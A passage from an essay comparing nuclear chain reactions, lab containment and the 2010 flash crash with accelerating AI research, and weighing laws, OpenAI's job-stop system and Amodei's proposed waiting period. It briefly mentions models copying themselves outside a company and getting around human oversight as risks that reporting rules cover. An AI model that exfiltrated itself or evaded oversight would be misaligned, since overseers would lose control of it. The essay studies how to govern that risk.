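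Delayed neutrons keep power growth slow only while the prompt neutrons can't sustain the reaction alone. At a k of 1.001, the prompt neutrons' own reproduction number is 1.001 × 0.9935, or about 0.994. If k rises above roughly 1.0065, the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves, and the power can multiply many times within a second.

Most power reactors also have strong negative feedback. Their cooling water slows neutrons down, which makes them more likely to split uranium. If the reactor overheats, some of the water expands or boils away, and the reaction weakens. Hotter fuel also absorbs more neutrons without splitting. Both effects work even if the operators do nothing.

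The reactor at Chernobyl used graphite to slow its neutrons, so the water mainly absorbed them. When water boiled, more neutrons remained to split uranium, which produced more heat and more steam. During a test on 26 April 1986, the operators ran the reactor at low power, where this loop was stronger than the damping from the fuel. They had also withdrawn nearly all the control rods, which absorb neutrons. When they pressed the emergency button, the rods took about 18 seconds to go in fully, and their graphite tips at first strengthened the reaction in the lower part of the core. The power surged within seconds, and explosions destroyed the reactor.

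Engineers later modified the other reactors of this type, cutting the feedback from steam to less than a fifth of its former strength and adding a shutdown system that works in about 2.5 seconds. But stopping a chain reaction doesn't always end the danger. The reactors running at Fukushima in 2011 shut down correctly after the earthquake, but their fuel kept producing heat, and three cores melted after the tsunami disabled the cooling.

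### Laboratories

Researchers who study a dangerous virus often can't lower its reproduction number, so they limit whom it can reach. In the most secure laboratories they wear sealed suits, and the air pressure is lower inside than outside, so any leak draws air inwards. These precautions are required from the first experiment, whether or not anybody sells a product.

Containment sometimes fails. In 1978 smallpox infected Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham. She died, and her mother caught the disease but survived. Health workers vaccinated and isolated their contacts, and the outbreak ended. In 2004 the SARS virus escaped from a Beijing laboratory, infecting nine people and killing one. Officials recognised the outbreak only about four weeks after the first researcher fell ill. They still stopped it, partly because SARS spreads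 mainly from people who already have symptoms. The same delay could have been disastrous with a virus that spreads before symptoms appear.

Scientists have also paused research before any accident occurred. In January 2012, leading influenza researchers announced a 60-day halt to experiments that could make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals, but the halt lasted about a year while governments reviewed their rules. It was relatively easy to organise because few laboratories did this work and their leaders signed the announcement.

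### Markets and the flash crash

Exchanges can stop a runaway process faster than any laboratory or government. The best-known case is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by staff of the two agencies that regulate American futures and stock markets.

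Prices were already falling that afternoon because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The fund's program was set to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price.

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts at first. At about 2:41 they began to sell, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. This raised trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Other buyers withdrew, and the E-Mini lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

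At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. Individual stocks had no such pause. Many automated traders had stopped buying because the prices looked wrong, so some sellers found only token offers to buy at a cent a share. In 20 minutes, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from the shares' values just before. The Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, at its lowest. Most prices had recovered by 3 p.m., and the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades.

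The official report blamed one large sale combined with a loss of buyers. It did not mention Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who had placed large orders that day and cancelled them before they went through. Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation in 2016, but experts disagree about how much his orders contributed.

Single stocks also have "mini flash crashes", which last a second or two at most. *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) found that a single order caused most of the price change in at least 60% of cases. Many people had assumed that the cause was trading programs reacting to each other. A sudden jump is therefore weak evidence of a feedback loop. A limit on order size prevents crashes caused by a single order, while a trading halt is more useful against a cascade.

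After 2010, American regulators added trading pauses for individual stocks, and later a system that blocks trades too far from recent prices. But a badly designed halt can make a fall worse. In January 2016 China began to halt trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On the rule's fourth day, the market closed within half an hour of opening, probably in part because investors hurried to sell while they still could. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

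### The rules that AI companies face now

Three laws cover some of what AI developers do before release. Under the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, a developer should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, including one in which a model copies itself outside the company. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models and to send the state a summary, normally every three months. These developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting safety incidents.

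These laws cover AI systems that escape control more fully than AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company complies with the European and Californian rules. It covers internal deployment only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Chan and colleagues conclude that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI in AI research or don't specify what companies should measure.

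The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, welcomed the Accord but warned that a single company could endanger the public by abandoning its commitments.

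OpenAI's system for stopping a job's output within 35 seconds is much faster than any of the laws. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, output also stops if the system itself fails, much as control rods in many reactors drop into the core when the power goes out. NDTV attributes the 35-second delay to stored permissions that jobs can use briefly without checking again, and reports that OpenAI hopes to eliminate the delay.

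| Measure | Keeps the process below its threshold | Notices growth early | Stops it quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Sets no limit on automated research | Reports of the worst incidents within days | The Commission can restrict a model, but only after a formal procedure |
| California's SB 53 | No | Risk summaries every few months; incident reports within 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Incident reports within 72 hours from 2027 | No |
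| White House Accord | Depends on standards due in January | Outside auditors by the end of December | Depends on the same standards |
| OpenAI's Control Room | No | Relies on separate monitoring | Within 35 seconds, on OpenAI's own computers |

The 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to stop a job, and in the September incident that decision took more than two hours. The Chicago exchange didn't need anyone to decide, because it had set in advance what would trigger a pause. OpenAI could also let its clearest alarms trigger a pause automatically, though this would interrupt some harmless work.

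OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a rule closer to those of laboratories, requiring developers to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error, before continuing it. OpenAI admits that such documents can't yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

### Preparing limits before anyone needs them

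Chan and colleagues argued in September 2026 that new laws would fall far behind an acceleration in AI research, so governments should prepare their responses in advance and activate them as evidence accumulates. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Governments could start by requiring AI developers to report information that only the companies have, such as the share of their research that AI systems do and how fast software is becoming more efficient. Developers could also report how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and AI labour. Economists need the budget breakdown to estimate whether automated research would keep accelerating. Outside evaluators could test models before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies, as inspectors do at American nuclear plants and large banks.

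Chan and colleagues also suggest limits. A government could require better monitoring before a company expands its automated research, or cap how much capabilities may rise in a given period. Data centre operators could prepare ways to pause particular jobs. Some automated research could run only on computers with no outside connection. Chan and colleagues present these as options to consider and don't say at what level each should take effect.

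### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay from September, called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five elements for a law:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- evaluators inside companies
- a speed limit on AI that improves itself
- limits on the pace of the most advanced models

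According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the proposed law would require companies to assess a new frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, and regulators could block training as well as release. The law would apply only to the companies with the most advanced models.

The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable model to develop later frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The company has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

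A simple model shows what such a wait can do. Suppose AI does all the research, and the speed of progress is proportional to the ability of the best model that researchers may use. Let T be the doubling time of AI's ability without a wait, w the wait, and D the doubling time with it. The best usable model is then always w days old, so it is weaker than the newest by a factor of 2^(w/D). Research slows by the same factor, which gives

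D = T × 2^(w/D).

| Doubling time without a wait | With 14 days | With 60 days | With 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 189 days | 218 days | 235 days |
| 30 days | 39 days | 60 days | 72 days |
| 10 days | 17 days | 34 days | 43 days |

A waiting period before new models can do research barely affects slow progress but greatly slows fast progress, when people most need time. It doesn't stop the growth, because models that have finished the waiting period continue the research.

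*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a more detailed model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had hoped pacing would gain a year or two. The forecast depends on assumptions about automated research. But as in the simple model, the delay is short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

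The waiting period would only slow the acceleration, as delayed neutrons slow a chain reaction. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which can also bring a reaction below its threshold. The delay protects people only if everything exempt from it is too weak to sustain the acceleration alone. Developers could keep improving older models, or release several small upgrades that don't individually count as "much more capable". Amodei's fifth principle fits the control rod comparison better, because it would block models whose abilities had passed a limit without matching improvements in safety. However, Diario TI notes that the essay proposes no values for these limits and leaves an agency to set them.

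Some critics want developers to stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If six generations of models remain before AI becomes critically dangerous, which Häggström considers optimistic, the waits add up to at most 84 days. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders propose banning superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and the world would lose the benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would determine this.

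### How to measure the distance to a threshold

A limit on AI progress is hard to enforce if nobody knows how close AI is to an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no precise definition of when one begins. According to Mowshowitz in *Being Against Handoverism*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks keeping AI under human control would require a cap on the rate of progress, but knows no good way to set one.

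OpenAI proposes that companies agree on limits and prove that their safeguards work before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The proposal does not set the first limit, and perplexity does not measure how much a model speeds up the development of the next one.

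Enrico Fermi's team solved a similar problem in 1942, when it started the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago. Below the threshold, the reaction multiplies the output of a steady neutron source by 1/(1 − k), just as an outbreak multiplies its first cases, so measuring the total gives k. The team pulled out the last control rod in stages, waited after each one for the neutron count to level off, and used the results to predict when the count would keep rising instead.

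Researchers could in principle estimate the strength of the AI loop in the same way, by measuring how much it multiplies the progress from extra staff or computing power. This is difficult in practice because companies continually increase both, and the full effect takes longer to appear as the threshold gets closer. The spending data that Chan and colleagues want would improve the estimate but not make it precise. A regulator could allow for the imprecision by setting the limit well below the estimated threshold. A waiting period requires even less information, because the regulator only has to judge whether a new model is much better than the last.

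### Who controls the brake?

A government that can stop AI training can misuse that power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei would give officials a kill switch without explaining who controls the officials, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Chan and colleagues give the example of a government slowing research at every company except one it favours. But they argue that uncontrolled acceleration could also give one company or state more power than any institution could check. Both dangers are reasons to make the power narrow, with published triggers, equal treatment of companies and quick court review. A rule that pauses any training run above a stated limit is harder to abuse than a general power to stop whatever officials consider unsafe.

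Le Pogam also thinks that rules for companies with many lawyers let those companies shape the rules and keep others out. Amodei's exemption for smaller companies partly addresses this, but a small company that catches up would then face the full cost of audits and evaluators. The waiting period could put the leader at a disadvantage. If it applies only to models that advance the frontier, as in Anthropic's own version, rivals could use their new models immediately while they catch up. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply, which a company seeking protection from the law would not normally request.

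Voluntary measures raise more suspicion. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its shares began trading, and that no outsider can check the original training date. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work, which is exempt from the 14-day wait. Evaluators with good access could check both the date and the exemptions, but Mowshowitz says companies have not given them all the access they promised. He also doubts that risk reports will restrain a company that merely wants to satisfy the law, since Anthropic already has one safety framework for California and a separate one of its own. These are good reasons to prefer a law with outside inspection to a promise.

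### Rivals who do not stop

In September the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported Amodei's call for a slowdown. President Trump rejected it, and China's state-run Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Google has released four new frontier models since mid-October. Amodei notes in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* that companies may also need the government's help to slow down together, because some forms of coordination could be illegal.

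A law would bind every American company at once, but not Chinese ones. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Gould and Bostock are right, a 60-day wait that applied only in the United States would use up a third to two thirds of that lead. Amodei would protect the lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stopping remote access to data centres and guarding models against theft. These measures might preserve the lead, but they would not slow a Chinese developer that had already caught up.

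An agreement between the two countries would solve more of the problem, but each would need to know that the other was keeping to it. The influenza researchers could largely trust each other in 2012 because they were few and knew one another's work. Chan and colleagues want governments to start preparing tools now for verifying limits on AI, and to share information about incidents. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China. A hotline could help each government learn of an accident in the other country in time to respond, though it can't enforce a limit.
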